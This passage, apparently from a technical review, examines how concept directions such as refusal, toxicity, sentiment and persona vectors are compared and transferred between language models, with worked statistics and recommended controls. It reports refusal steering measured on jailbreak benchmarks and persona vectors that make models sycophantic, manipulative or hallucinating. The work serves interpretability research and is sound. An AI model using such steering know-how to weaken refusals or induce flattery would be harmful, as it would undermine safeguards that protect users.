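Four of the contrasts take their positive and negative texts from different datasets. The toxicity contrast, for example, compares toxic comments with news articles, so its direction probably also encodes the difference between comments and news. This does not explain the high average, because without Gemma the six contrasts that each use a single dataset average 0.78, close to the 0.81 for the other four.

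The choice of layers probably inflates the figure somewhat, because Kim and Han picked each model's layer from seven depths to maximise the same cosine they report. They chose layers at three eighths of Llama's depth and six eighths of Qwen's. They found that the cosine changes little over a broad range of middle layers, which limits the inflation.

Correlated anchors could matter more. Within one model, the cosine between the anchor coordinates of two directions u and v is

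uᵀSv / √(uᵀSu × vᵀSv), where S = ZᵀZ

Suppose the anchors vary mostly along one axis, so that S = diag(100, 1), and take u = (1, 2) and v = (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine is −0.6, but in anchor coordinates it is (100 − 4) / (100 + 4), or 0.92. Two directions that point largely apart look almost identical because each has a small component along the axis where the anchors vary most. Any pair of directions from two models could gain similarity in the same way.

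Real activations can be this lopsided. Gabriel and colleagues found that two principal components accounted for 98 to 99.8% of the variance across the middle layers of four small transformers. But they averaged activations over all tokens, and the last-token activations that Kim and Han use may be more balanced.

Comparing directions for different concepts, such as refusal in Llama and sentiment in Qwen, would show how much this matters. If those cosines average 0.1, then 0.79 is strong evidence that directions for the same concept match across models, but if they average 0.7, most of the 0.79 comes from something all the directions share. Kim and Han do not report these cosines. They show the directions in a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional picture that keeps near neighbours together. Directions for the same concept form clusters, with refusal near toxicity and mathematics near scientific reasoning.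 Directions for the same concept therefore tend to be the most similar, but t-SNE does not preserve how much more similar they are, so cosines of 0.79 and 0.70 could produce much the same picture as 0.79 and 0.1. Subtracting each model's average direction over the ten concepts before computing the cosines would remove the shared part.

The choice of anchors also makes agreement more likely on some concepts. The anchors come from 15 benchmarks with 20 prompts each, and include 40 mathematics problems and 120 prompts about safety or toxicity. Three of the benchmarks also supply positive texts for the mathematics, factual and toxicity directions, although no prompt appears in both sets. Any model that separates mathematics from other text will give its mathematics direction high values on the 40 mathematics anchors and lower values on the rest. A high anchor cosine therefore means that two directions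 rank the anchor prompts similarly, but the directions could still differ on text that the anchors barely cover.

### Anchor coordinates on an unseen model

To test detection, Kim and Han trained probes on the anchor coordinates of labelled texts from four models and applied them to the fifth. When the fifth model was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, the probes picked the right concept out of ten for 80 to 86% of the texts, and the average AUROC for separating positive from negative examples was 0.93 to 0.96. When it was Gemma, accuracy was 16%, where chance is 10%, and the AUROC was 0.74.

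The number of anchors hardly affected accuracy. With Mistral as the unseen model, accuracy was 83.2% with 75 anchors and 83.8% with 300. The probes separated positive from negative examples of each concept but confused related concepts with each other. In Mistral, the AUROC was 0.97 for racial bias and 0.98 for gender bias, but the probes labelled almost every example of racial bias as gender bias.

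The probes learn their own weights, so these results test the anchor coordinates of texts rather than the transferred directions. Probes trained on Gemma alone had an average AUROC of 0.92 on Mistral, close to the 0.94 to 0.95 for probes trained on Llama, Qwen or Phi alone. So detection can transfer well in at least one direction, from Gemma to Mistral, despite Gemma's low cosines of about 0.2.

To test steering, they mapped directions from the other four models into Mistral and compared them with Mistral's native directions and one random vector. The table gives the change in each score as the steering strength α goes from −5 to 5.

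| Score in Mistral | Mapped | Native | Random | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, WildJailbreak | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Refusal, XSTest | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Anger minus joy | 0.53 | 1.17 | −0.12 | 0.45 |

Refusal also transferred well to JailbreakBench and XSTest, although the labelled refusal examples came only from WildJailbreak. However, XSTest had supplied 20 of the 300 anchor prompts. The refusal score is the share of replies that the classifier LlamaGuard 3 marks as safe, so an evasive or garbled reply can also count as a refusal. Sentiment and emotion kept a little under half of the native effect. For gender and racial bias, neither the mapped nor the native direction had a consistent effect. On mathematics problems, steering with either direction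 reduced accuracy from 64% to 7% or less at both extremes, and the random vector reduced it to about 15%. Most of this damage comes from the strength of the steering, so we can learn little about a mathematics direction from this test.

### Correlating similarity tables

A similarity table describes each direction by its cosines with other directions in the same model. The researcher computes one table per model and correlates the two, usually by rank. Because every cosine is computed within a single model, the two models can have different widths, and rotating either model's activation space doesn't change the result.

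Four concepts give six cosines in each model. Suppose the values are as follows.

| Pair of concepts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal and toxicity | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Sentiment and mathematics | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal and mathematics | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Toxicity and mathematics | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Refusal and sentiment | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Toxicity and sentiment | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The order is the same in both models except that two neighbouring pairs swap places with each other. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35), or 0.94. This is weak evidence because there are only 24 ways to assign four labels to four directions. Even a perfect match would have a probability of at least 1/24, or about 0.04, if the labels were random. Ten concepts give 45 cosines and more than 3.6 million possible assignments, which allows a much stricter test.

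A similarity table can miss differences between models. If a concept is perpendicular to all the others in both models, its similarities to them are all zero, so two unrelated directions with the same label would look like a match. Two models can also have different tables even though a linear map connects them perfectly, because a map that stretches some directions more than others changes the angles between concepts.

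### Five small models and a control that nearly erased the result

Gabriel and colleagues applied similarity tables to four transformers (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Pythia-1.4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and OLMo-1B) and to Mamba-1.4B, a state-space model that compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state instead of using attention. Their tables compare texts and categories of text, not concept directions, but the same controls apply to directions.

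The correlation of 0.81 mentioned earlier for the eight prose categories was not far above the average of 0.63 for shuffled labels. The shuffled values varied widely (standard deviation 0.12), so the real value exceeded only 95.2% of them (p ≈ 0.048). Gabriel and colleagues called this evidence marginal and did not build on it.

If two models represent individual texts similarly, the averages of any 20 texts will also have similar relations in both, so the models could still correspond despite the baseline of 0.63. The test left in doubt whether they agreed about the categories beyond their agreement about the texts. A table of concept directions has the same problem. The corresponding control is to split the same prompts into random positive and negative sets, extract a direction from each split, and correlate the two models' tables of these directions.

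Comparing the 160 individual texts gave a clearer result. At the final layer, the models' distance tables had a mean correlation of 0.64, and 0.65 for a second set of new texts. Shuffling the texts gave correlations around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. A text's nearest neighbour was the same in two models for 32% of the texts in the first set and 41% in the second, compared with 0.6% by chance. Text length and word rarity explained little of this similarity.

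The agreement varied strongly with depth. It was 0.90 to 0.93 at the embedding layer, where texts that share words look similar in any model. It fell to 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle layers and recovered at the final layer. Wolfram and Schein, by contrast, found that middle layers matched about as well as late ones.

Part of this difference may come from which tokens each study used. Gabriel and colleagues averaged over every token, including the first, which has an unusually large activation. Wolfram and Schein used only the last token. If the first token dominates the average, it hides the differences between texts, and most of the remaining variation lies along a few directions. That would fit the finding that two components account for 98 to 99.8% of the variance. Repeating the depth comparison without the first token would test this explanation.

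A similarity table and a fitted map can give different results for the same model, as they did for Mamba. At the final layer, the four pairs that included Mamba shared the fewest nearest neighbours. But when Gabriel and colleagues fitted linear maps between all pairs of models, the most accurate of the 20 maps was one between Mamba and SmolLM2, with 97% retrieval. They suggest that Mamba's activations are rotated or scaled differently rather than incompatible with the other models' activations. Rotation doesn't change a similarity table, so if they are right, the poor match would have to come from scaling.

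### CKA and single directions

Linear CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, condenses a comparison of text similarities into one number. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations for the same n texts, with one row per text and the mean subtracted from each column. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The same number results from taking the n × n tables of dot products between texts, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and computing the cosine between them as if each were one long vector. A value of 1 means that the tables are proportional. Rotating either model or rescaling all its activations leaves CKA unchanged.

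The score depends mainly on the directions along which the activations vary most. Suppose both models have a main pattern of variation across the texts with strength 10, and this pattern is identical in the two. Each model also has a concept with strength 1, but the texts that score high on it in one model are unrelated to those that score high in the other. If all three patterns are perpendicular and have unit length, then

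CKA = (10 × 10) / (√(10² + 1²) × √(10² + 1²)) = 100 / 101 ≈ 0.99

CKA is nearly perfect even though the models disagree completely about the concept. A low CKA is no more informative about the concept, because the models could differ only in the dominant pattern.

CKA can also compare a single direction in each model. If we project every text onto u in model A and onto v in model B, X and Y are single columns of scores, and CKA is the squared correlation between them. This measures whether the directions rank the same texts alike. The anchor method does almost the same, since Z norm(v) is the list of the anchors' scores along v. For concept directions, ordinary correlation is better than squared correlation because it keeps the sign, so a direction for positive sentiment is not matched with one for negative sentiment.

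### A consensus rotation and where it stops working

Gabriel and colleagues also built a shared space for all five models. This does require fitting, but no model serves as the target. They centred each model's activations and reduced them to 100 principal components, giving a matrix X_m for model m. They then looked for one rotation R_m per model and a consensus G that minimise

‖X₁R₁ − G‖² + … + ‖X₅R₅ − G‖², where G is the average of the five rotated matrices

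The procedure, called generalised Procrustes analysis, rotates each model towards the current average, recomputes the average, and repeats until the result stops changing.

At the final layer, retrieval through this space was 91% accurate on the first set of texts and 93% on the second, where chance was 3%. Separate least-squares maps between each pair of models reached 82% and 85%. In the middle layers the separate maps did better, with 56 to 67% accuracy compared with 26 to 40% for the consensus space. The separate maps are a weak baseline because each fitted up to 2,048 × 2,048 coefficients to only 128 training texts, without a ridge penalty.

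A space fitted on prose did not work for every kind of text. Gabriel and colleagues tested it on types of content not used in the fit, with pools of ten texts, so chance was 10%.

| Content | Retrieval |
|---|---|
| Commands | 90% |
| Bare lists | 90% |
| Ordinary prose with many numbers | 81% |
| Mathematical expressions | 30% |
| Notation with many symbols and few numerals | 24% |

Symbols seem to cause the failure, since the space handled numbers in prose well. With only ten texts per type, though, the boundary is approximate. Accuracy was also low for source code and non-English text, at 45%. When the researchers added such texts to the fit, accuracy rose to 84% for them and fell from 92% to 90% for prose. A shared space that works for sentiment or refusal may therefore fail for a concept whose examples are mostly formulas or code, unless the fitting texts include such material.

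### Reading a direction as token scores

The tokens in a model's vocabulary can serve as anchors. The final matrix U turns an activation into one score per token, so Uv lists how much adding v to the final activation changes each score, ignoring the last normalisation. A direction for positive sentiment might raise the scores of "wonderful" and "great" and lower that of "awful". In a copy of the model whose activations are rotated by R, the matrix becomes URᵀ and the direction becomes Rv, so their product is still Uv.

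To compare two models, one computes both lists, keeps the tokens that occur in both vocabularies, subtracts each list's mean and takes the cosine between the two lists. Subtracting the mean matters because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

Within a single model, this calculation is closely related to the causal inner product, which Park, Choe and Veitch proposed in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). They start from the fact that the token scores alone do not determine which directions are perpendicular. Multiplying the final activations by any invertible matrix and correcting U to compensate leaves every score the same but changes the angles. They therefore look for an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, are perpendicular.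 For two steering directions, their solution amounts to

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C v

where C is the covariance matrix of the rows of U over the vocabulary. (They state it for differences between rows of U, where the inverse of C takes its place.)

For example, let C = diag(4, 1), so the token scores respond twice as strongly to the first coordinate as to the second. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. Under the causal inner product, their cosine is (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6, because both act on the output mainly through the first coordinate.

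It follows from the definition of covariance that uᵀCv is the covariance, over all tokens, between the scores in Uu and those in Uv. Correlating two lists of token scores in one model therefore gives the cosine under the causal inner product. Correlating lists from two models extends this to the tokens they share, which goes beyond what Park and colleagues prove.

The method is most reliable near the output. A direction from the middle of the network acts mostly through later layers, which multiplying by U skips. A refusal direction at half depth may add little directly to the score of "Sorry" but still cause later layers to produce a refusal.

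Tokenisers limit the comparison further, because it can use only tokens that the models share. These tend to be common English words and short fragments, so a concept expressed through longer or non-English words may largely be missed. *Ventriloquist LLMs* reports an overlap of only about 0.06 between Gemma and non-Gemma models. Low overlap can be partly superficial, because tokenisers mark a leading space with different symbols. Anyone matching tokens by their text should convert these markers to a common form first.

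### A comparison of diffusion models that mixes two measures

*Steering Without Breaking* used token scores to compare diffusion language models, which generate text by starting from masked or corrupted tokens and refining all positions in parallel. MDLM and SEDD share the GPT-2 architecture, training data and size (124 million parameters), but have different training objectives. Dream (7 billion parameters) and LLaDA (8 billion) have other architectures, but their training objectives are in the same family as MDLM's.

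For each model and attribute, the researchers took the 50 feature directions that best separated contrasting texts, such as positive and negative film reviews. The directions came from sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into many features. For each feature in one model, they found the most similar of the 50 in the other model, then averaged the similarity scores of these best matches.

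| Pair | Measure | Average best match | Highest single match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM and SEDD | Raw cosine | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| MDLM and Dream | Token scores | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| MDLM and LLaDA | Token scores | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The paper concludes that the training objective shapes the geometry of features more than the architecture does. It describes the features of MDLM and SEDD as nearly orthogonal.

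The paper justifies using raw cosines for this pair by the models' equal width and shared architecture, which is not enough without shared starting weights. The reported values are also what unrelated coordinates would produce. Cosines between random directions in 768 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, so the highest of 50 averages about 0.08 and the highest of all 2,500 pairs is about 0.13. If SEDD were an exact copy of MDLM with randomly rotated coordinates, the values would be roughly the same, so they are no evidence that the two models' features differ.

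The values for the other pairs are hard to interpret for a different reason. The scores of related tokens rise and fall together, so unrelated features can have larger cosines than random vectors of the same dimension. The paper takes the near-zero average over all 2,500 pairs as a sign that the best matches are genuine. But when values scatter widely, the best of 50 can be high even if the average is 0. For example, if the cosines between unrelated features had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 50 would average about 0.22, close to the result for MDLM and Dream.

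MDLM and Dream share 42,284 tokens, about 84% of GPT-2's vocabulary but less than a third of Dream's, and the number of shared tokens was not the main problem. A fair test of the paper's claim would also apply the token scores to MDLM and SEDD. It would also match features for different attributes, such as sentiment in MDLM with topic in Dream, to see how high the best matches score when the features should not correspond.

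### From sparse autoencoders to crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + a constant

Each dᵢ is a direction in the model's space, and each fᵢ is the strength of feature i for the current token. Nearly all the fᵢ are 0. The dictionary is much larger than the hidden width because a model may represent more concepts than it has coordinates by using overlapping directions. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as legal language or insults.

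A crosscoder, a design that Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one dictionary for two models. It reads the activations of both for the same text and computes a single list of strengths, which it uses to rebuild each model's activation with that model's own directions. Leaving out constants,

f = TopK(½(E_A h_A + E_B h_B))

h_A ≈ f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …, and h_B ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + …

The matrices E_A and E_B convert the activations into feature strengths, and TopK sets all but the largest to 0. Training minimises the combined squared reconstruction error for both models. Each feature has the same strength in both models, so aᵢ and bᵢ contribute to reconstructing the two activations on the same tokens. If feature 7 responds to flattery, a₇ is the flattery direction in model A and b₇ is the one in model B. This pairing does not require the models to differ by a rotation.

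This training favours shared features, because a single shared feature can reduce the reconstruction error for both models. The crosscoder may therefore pair directions that only roughly correspond. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* counters this by reserving 5% of the dictionary for each model and sharing the remaining 90%. The reserved features can only help to reconstruct their own model's activations.

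The main crosscoder compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. It had 131,072 features, about 200 of them active per token. It was trained on 100 million aligned pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, far more data than a rotation map needs. It explained about 82% of the variance in the activations, so the dictionary misses some of what either model represents.

### Carrying persona vectors from Llama to Qwen

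The researchers tested the shared features with persona vectors, which are concept directions for character traits. Without using the crosscoder, they extracted vectors for evil, hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour from Llama. They then transferred each one to Qwen in three steps.

1. Find the ten shared features whose Llama directions aᵢ have the highest cosines with the persona vector.
2. Average the ten matching Qwen directions bᵢ, using those cosines as weights.
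3. Scale the result to the length of the original vector.

The sycophantic vector made both models excessively agreeable and flattering, and the hallucinating vector made both invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made Llama dark and nihilistic, and Qwen manipulative and predatory. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* calls this strong evidence of a meaningfully aligned space.

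The evidence consists of sample replies with and without steering. Comparing them shows that the vectors had some effect, but there are no scores over many prompts, so the reliability of the effect is unknown. The test also doesn't try a random combination of ten Qwen features, which would show whether any strong steering makes Qwen behave oddly. It doesn't include persona vectors extracted from Qwen itself either, and these are needed to calculate a transfer ratio.

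The researchers checked that the persona vectors were not just copies of features in the dictionary. The highest cosine with any Llama feature was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. These low cosines make the test harder, but they also leave it unclear how much of each vector the first step preserves. If the ten Llama directions are perpendicular, the cosine between their weighted sum and the original vector is the square root of the sum of the squared cosines. The reported values give 0.79 for sycophancy, 0.85 for evil and 0.73 for hallucination. Features for related content usually overlap, so the true values are probably lower.

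The selected features also raise doubts about what was transferred. For the evil vector, they include descriptions of torture, manipulation and fraud, which fit the trait. For the hallucinating vector, the closest matches are formal or technical writing, corporate language and numbered lists. The mapped vector could make Qwen write in an official style in which invented facts sound natural, without carrying over whatever makes Llama invent them. Researchers could test the choice of features by rebuilding each persona vector from the ten Llama directions and steering Llama with the result. If this produced the same behaviour as the original vector, a weaker effect in Qwen would suggest a problem with the pairing of features rather than the choice of ten.

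### Features that seem to belong to one model

The reserved features help test whether a direction can instead lack a counterpart in the other model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Steering each feature on 30 prompts changed the answers of the model it came from but had almost no effect on the other model.

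To measure such differences more generally, the researchers trained a separate affine map between the models, used it to transfer features from one to the other, and steered both models with them. A language model then rated how similar the effects were. Features with no similar effect in the other model received the highest exclusivity score, 5.

A high score does not mean that the other model lacks the concept. A random sample of Llama features with a score of 5 includes features for hiking trails and severe winter weather, which Qwen surely represents in some form. Both models' reserved sets also contain features for hacking instructions, violence and medical misinformation, which suggests that the crosscoder sometimes fails to pair equivalent directions. The paper claims only that the direction has no direct linear analogue in the other model.

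Even that narrower claim depends on the affine map, and the published formula for it may contain an error. The formula maps a feature direction d to Wd + b, but the constant b should be left out when mapping a direction. Including it would shift every transferred feature by the same unrelated vector and could make features look more exclusive than they are. In the sample outputs, Qwen repeats phrases about "the user" for several unrelated features. A shared offset would explain this, but it could also be how Qwen usually breaks down under strong steering. Repeating the scoring without b would show whether the offset affects the results.

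The dictionary also varies between training runs. The researchers trained three crosscoders that differed only in random seed, each with 5% of its features reserved for each model. The feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party appeared in all three, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared in only two. The researchers did not repeat the persona transfers with the other two crosscoders, so it is unclear how much a mapped direction depends on the dictionary used.

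## Deciding whether a cosine is high or low: chance levels and controls

A cosine of 0.3 between a mapped and a native direction could be strong evidence of a shared concept, or it could be what the same procedure returns for two unrelated models. To tell which, a researcher needs to know the cosine expected by chance and the cosine expected if the concepts match perfectly.

### Two random directions

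Let v be a fixed unit vector in d dimensions, and let u be a random unit vector that is equally likely to point in any direction. If we rotate the axes so that v lies along the first one, the cosine between u and v is the first coordinate of u.

1. The vectors u and −u are equally likely, so the cosine has mean 0.
2. The squared coordinates of u sum to 1, and by symmetry each of the d squares has the same average, 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d.

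At d = 4,096, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, and 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03. A cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from the mean for random pairs.

### Effective dimension

The standard is too lenient because activations, and the directions extracted from them, vary much more along some axes than others. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the principal components, and draw two independent vectors with these variances and mean 0. Their dot product has variance λ₁² + λ₂² + …, and the squared length of each vector averages λ₁ + λ₂ + … The standard deviation of their cosine is therefore roughly

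1/√d_eff, where d_eff = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The effective dimension, d_eff, equals d if all d variances are equal. If 30 directions share all the variance equally, d_eff is 30, and the standard deviation of a chance cosine is 0.18. If those 30 directions hold 90% of the variance and the other 4,066 share the rest, d_eff is 37 and the standard deviation is 0.16. A cosine of 0.3 is then less than two standard deviations from chance.

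The figure of 30 is only an illustration. In the small transformers that Gabriel and colleagues studied, two components held at least 98% of the variance in the middle layers, which gives an effective dimension of about 2 at most and a standard deviation of about 0.7 for chance cosines. But those variances describe activations, and subtracting the activations for texts without the concept from those for texts with it can largely cancel a component that dominates every activation. A safer method is to extract directions for many unrelated contrasts and measure how widely their cosines scatter.

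### Shared parts that raise every cosine

Chance cosines need not centre on 0 either. A component shared by all of a model's directions raises every cosine between them, as the shared topic difference did in the earlier example. If it supplies half of each direction's squared length and the other parts are unrelated, the cosine is about 0.5. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) found a baseline of this size in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*. They extracted directions for seven concepts, including fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness, from three models with about 7 billion parameters each. In English, directions for different concepts had an average cosine of 0.56 in LLaMA2-chat and 0.49 in both Qwen-chat and BLOOMZ. When English directions were compared with French ones from the same model, the average was 0.92 to 0.95 for the same concept and 0.44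 to 0.54 for different concepts.

The gap shows that the cosine distinguished the concepts, as Xu and colleagues conclude. But a cosine of 0.5 between the English and French fairness directions would have been no higher than the baseline. Most of the contrasts pair an acceptable text with an unacceptable one, and the directions may share that difference.

A few very large coordinates have the same effect. For example, suppose two vectors in the same coordinate system each have 4,096 coordinates, of which ten equal 20 in both vectors and the rest are independently 1 or −1 at random. The ten large coordinates add 4,000 to the dot product, and the contributions of the others roughly cancel. Each vector's squared length is 4,000 + 4,086 = 8,086, so the cosine is about 0.49.

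Large coordinates can also lower a cosine by dominating the fit of a map. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, mapped refusal directions from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model. With a rotation fitted on raw activations, the mapped directions had cosines of 0.68 and 0.35 with Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction. When they rescaled each coordinate to the same spread before fitting, both cosines rose to 0.998. However, rescaling coordinates separately stretches the space, so the full map is no longer a pure rotation. They also describe fitting their maps on harmful and harmless prompts, the same contrast that defines the refusal direction, and this can produce a near-perfect cosine by itself.

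### How random data can give a cosine of 1

The columns of X are the source model's activations for the n texts used for fitting, and the columns of Y are the target model's activations for the same texts. We assume the columns of X are linearly independent, which requires n to be at most the source model's width.

1. The matrix XᵀX is then invertible, and M = Y(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ satisfies MX = Y. The map reproduces every target activation exactly.
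2. If the concept's own prompts are among the fitting texts, the source direction is a weighted sum of the columns of X. It can be written v_A = Xw, where w contains 1/n₊ for each of the n₊ texts with the concept, −1/n₋ for each of the n₋ texts without it, and 0 for all other texts. The native direction uses the same weights, so v_B = Yw.
3. Therefore Mv_A = MXw = Yw = v_B, and the cosine is 1.

The proof doesn't require X and Y to be related, so it holds even if Y comes from a random number generator. A contrast of 100 pairs uses 200 texts, far below the limit in a model with 4,096 coordinates.

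For example, suppose a text with the concept has source activation (2, 1) and target activation (0, 3), and a text without it has source activation (1, 1) and target activation (4, 1). The matrix with rows (−4, 8) and (2, −1) maps both source activations exactly to their targets. It also maps the source direction, (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), to the native direction, (0, 3) − (4, 1) = (−4, 2). The target values are arbitrary, and a different matrix would fit any others equally well.

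Ridge regression replaces XᵀX with XᵀX + λI in the formula for M. With λ = 1, the mapped direction in the example becomes (0, 1), and its cosine with the native direction drops to 0.45. But the penalty gives no general protection. If the source activations are perpendicular and all have squared length g, then XᵀX = gI and

Mv_A = g/(g + λ) × v_B

The mapped direction is shorter, but its cosine is still 1. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a ridge map fitted on pure noise would also give a shorter direction with a cosine close to 1. Ridge lowers the cosine only to the extent that it shrinks some parts of the direction more than others.

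A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it cannot fit arbitrary data exactly. But two sets of nearly perpendicular vectors with similar lengths are almost rotated copies of each other. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* They extracted directions for six emotions from vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and fitted rotations directly on the pairs of emotion directions. The table shows their results from Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL, where the raw cosine was about 0.

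| How the rotation was fitted and scored | Real directions, seven sets of stories or images | One model's directions replaced by random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted and scored on the same six emotions | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Fitted on five emotions and scored on the sixth | 0.13 to 0.45 | 0.00 to 0.02 |

A cosine of 0.30 in the second test was therefore informative, even though 0.87 in the first was not. Xing and colleagues also repeated the second test 500 times, shuffling one model's emotion labels each time. The averages with the real labels were 2.6 to 3.7 standard deviations above those with shuffled labels. Because they had subtracted the average of all six emotions from each direction, the other five directions still contained some information about the sixth. Shuffling the labels preserves this dependence, so it is a better control than random directions, which remove it.

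### The controls and what each rules out

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Refit the map on shuffled text pairs | The map finds the native direction from the target's overall variation, without any correspondence between texts |
| Send random source directions through the same map | The map pushes every input towards the native direction |
| Send other concepts through the same map | The similarity comes from something all the directions share |
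| Leave the concept's prompts out of the fit | The map has memorised the concept |
| Repeat everything with untrained models | The similarity comes from shared words, text length or architecture, not from training |
| Use a rotation in place of a flexible map | The map creates the similarity by stretching some directions |
| Compare two training runs of the same model | A low cosine reflects ordinary variation between runs, not a difference between families |

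If the two models have the same width, the raw cosine is worth computing before running any of these. It should be close to 0 for separately trained models. Xing and colleagues found raw cosines of 0.93 to 0.94 between directions extracted from stories in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5. But InternVL3.5's language model is based on Qwen3, so this pair is not a fair test of separately trained models.

**Shuffled pairs.** In Bosco and Srinivasan's experiment, shuffling the pairs lowered the cosine on held-out data from 0.95 to 0.17, which is still about ten times the standard deviation for random directions. One likely reason is that even a meaningless map produces outputs that point towards directions in which the target activations vary. A negative R² for the shuffled map, such as the −0.243 in Armstrong and colleagues' follow-up study, does not rule this out, because R² also depends on scale.

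One shuffle gives only one draw from the chance distribution. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeat it K times and compute

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p is 0.005. If the researcher searched for the best layer pair, each shuffle has to include the same search. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies each shuffle to all layers of a model and takes the highest score, so the chance distribution has the same selection bias as the real result.

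These corrections changed the conclusion of Gröger and colleagues' comparison of vision and language models. Earlier work had reported that models become more alike as they get larger. After correction, that trend largely disappeared for global measures such as CKA, while agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remained significant. Chance CKA rises with the ratio of width to number of texts. Two unrelated models, each with 4,096 coordinates that vary equally and independently, have a CKA of about 0.5 on 4,096 texts. The overlap expected by chance between two models' k nearest neighbours among n texts is only k/(n − 1), or about 0.5% for the ten neighbours among 2,048 texts that Wolfram and Schein used.

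A random source direction passed through Bosco and Srinivasan's ridge maps had a cosine as high as 0.515 with the native refusal direction. They conclude that claims of transfer should not rest on the cosine. The outputs of a map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts probably vary mainly along the refusal axis, so a map fitted on general text might give random directions cosines closer to 0. Because random directions can have positive or negative cosines, the average of many may be close to 0 even when individual values are large, so the spread is more informative.

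Directions for other concepts are a stricter control than random directions because they contain whatever the extraction method adds to every direction. Some of these concepts should be closely related to the one being tested, such as toxicity when testing refusal. If a mapped refusal direction has a higher cosine with the target model's refusal direction than with its mathematics direction, this shows only that the mapped direction has something to do with safety.

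**Held-out concepts.** Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a rotation cannot create the target's refusal direction, but the 0.87 for random emotion directions shows that it can come close when the fit includes the concept. Their more convincing test fitted the rotation and the probe on seven categories of prompts and tested them on the eighth. The transferred probe beat one transferred with a shuffled rotation in all 16 tests, eight for each of two source models. But the other seven categories also contrasted harmful and harmless prompts, so the fit still included the general concept of harm.

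The cleanest test is to fit the map between models on unrelated material. Xing and colleagues fitted a rotation on two models' activations for 3,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, without using any emotion directions. The average cosine for the six emotions rose from 0 to 0.47, compared with 0.02 for a random rotation. With 100 photographs, it was only 0.14. Rotations fitted on neutral faces gave 0.38 with 100 images and 0.70 with 3,000. A low cosine can therefore mean that the map was fitted on too little data or the wrong kind. Plotting the cosine against the number of texts used to fit the map shows whether it has levelled off.

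An untrained model has the same architecture and tokeniser as the trained one but random weights. Even with random weights, texts that share words have similar activations, so two untrained models may give similar directions for a contrast whose positive and negative texts use different vocabulary. Only the amount by which the trained models' cosine exceeds the untrained models' cosine can come from training.

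Comparing a rotation with a flexible map is most useful when the two give different results, as they did for sentiment transferred into Gemma in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

A second training run of the same model gives an upper reference for the cosine. If a concept's directions in the two runs have a cosine of 0.6 after mapping, then 0.55 between model families is nearly as high as one could expect. Developers rarely publish second runs of large models, so this control is often possible only with small ones.

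### One comparison from start to finish

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a researcher maps a refusal direction from model A, with 4,096 coordinates, to model B, with 3,584. She chose the layers in advance and fitted a rotation on 5,000 varied prompts, none of them from the refusal contrast.

| Measurement | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Mapped refusal and native refusal | 0.46 |
| Standard deviation for random directions, 1/√3,584 | 0.017 |
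| 199 rotations fitted on shuffled pairs | mean 0.05, highest 0.19 |
| Nine other concepts, mapped, and native refusal | mean 0.21 ignoring signs, highest 0.31 |
| Reliability ceiling, √(0.81 × 0.64) | 0.72 |

A cosine of 0.46 is 27 standard deviations above chance for random directions, but that comparison greatly overstates the evidence. None of the shuffled rotations reached 0.46, so p = 1/200 = 0.005. The result therefore depends on pairing the texts correctly. The baseline from other concepts is stricter. It shows that part of the similarity is not specific to refusal, but 0.46 is still higher than all nine of its values. Noise in the two estimated directions would limit their cosine to about 0.72 even if the true directions were identical.

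The result therefore lies about halfway between the baseline for other concepts and the ceiling:

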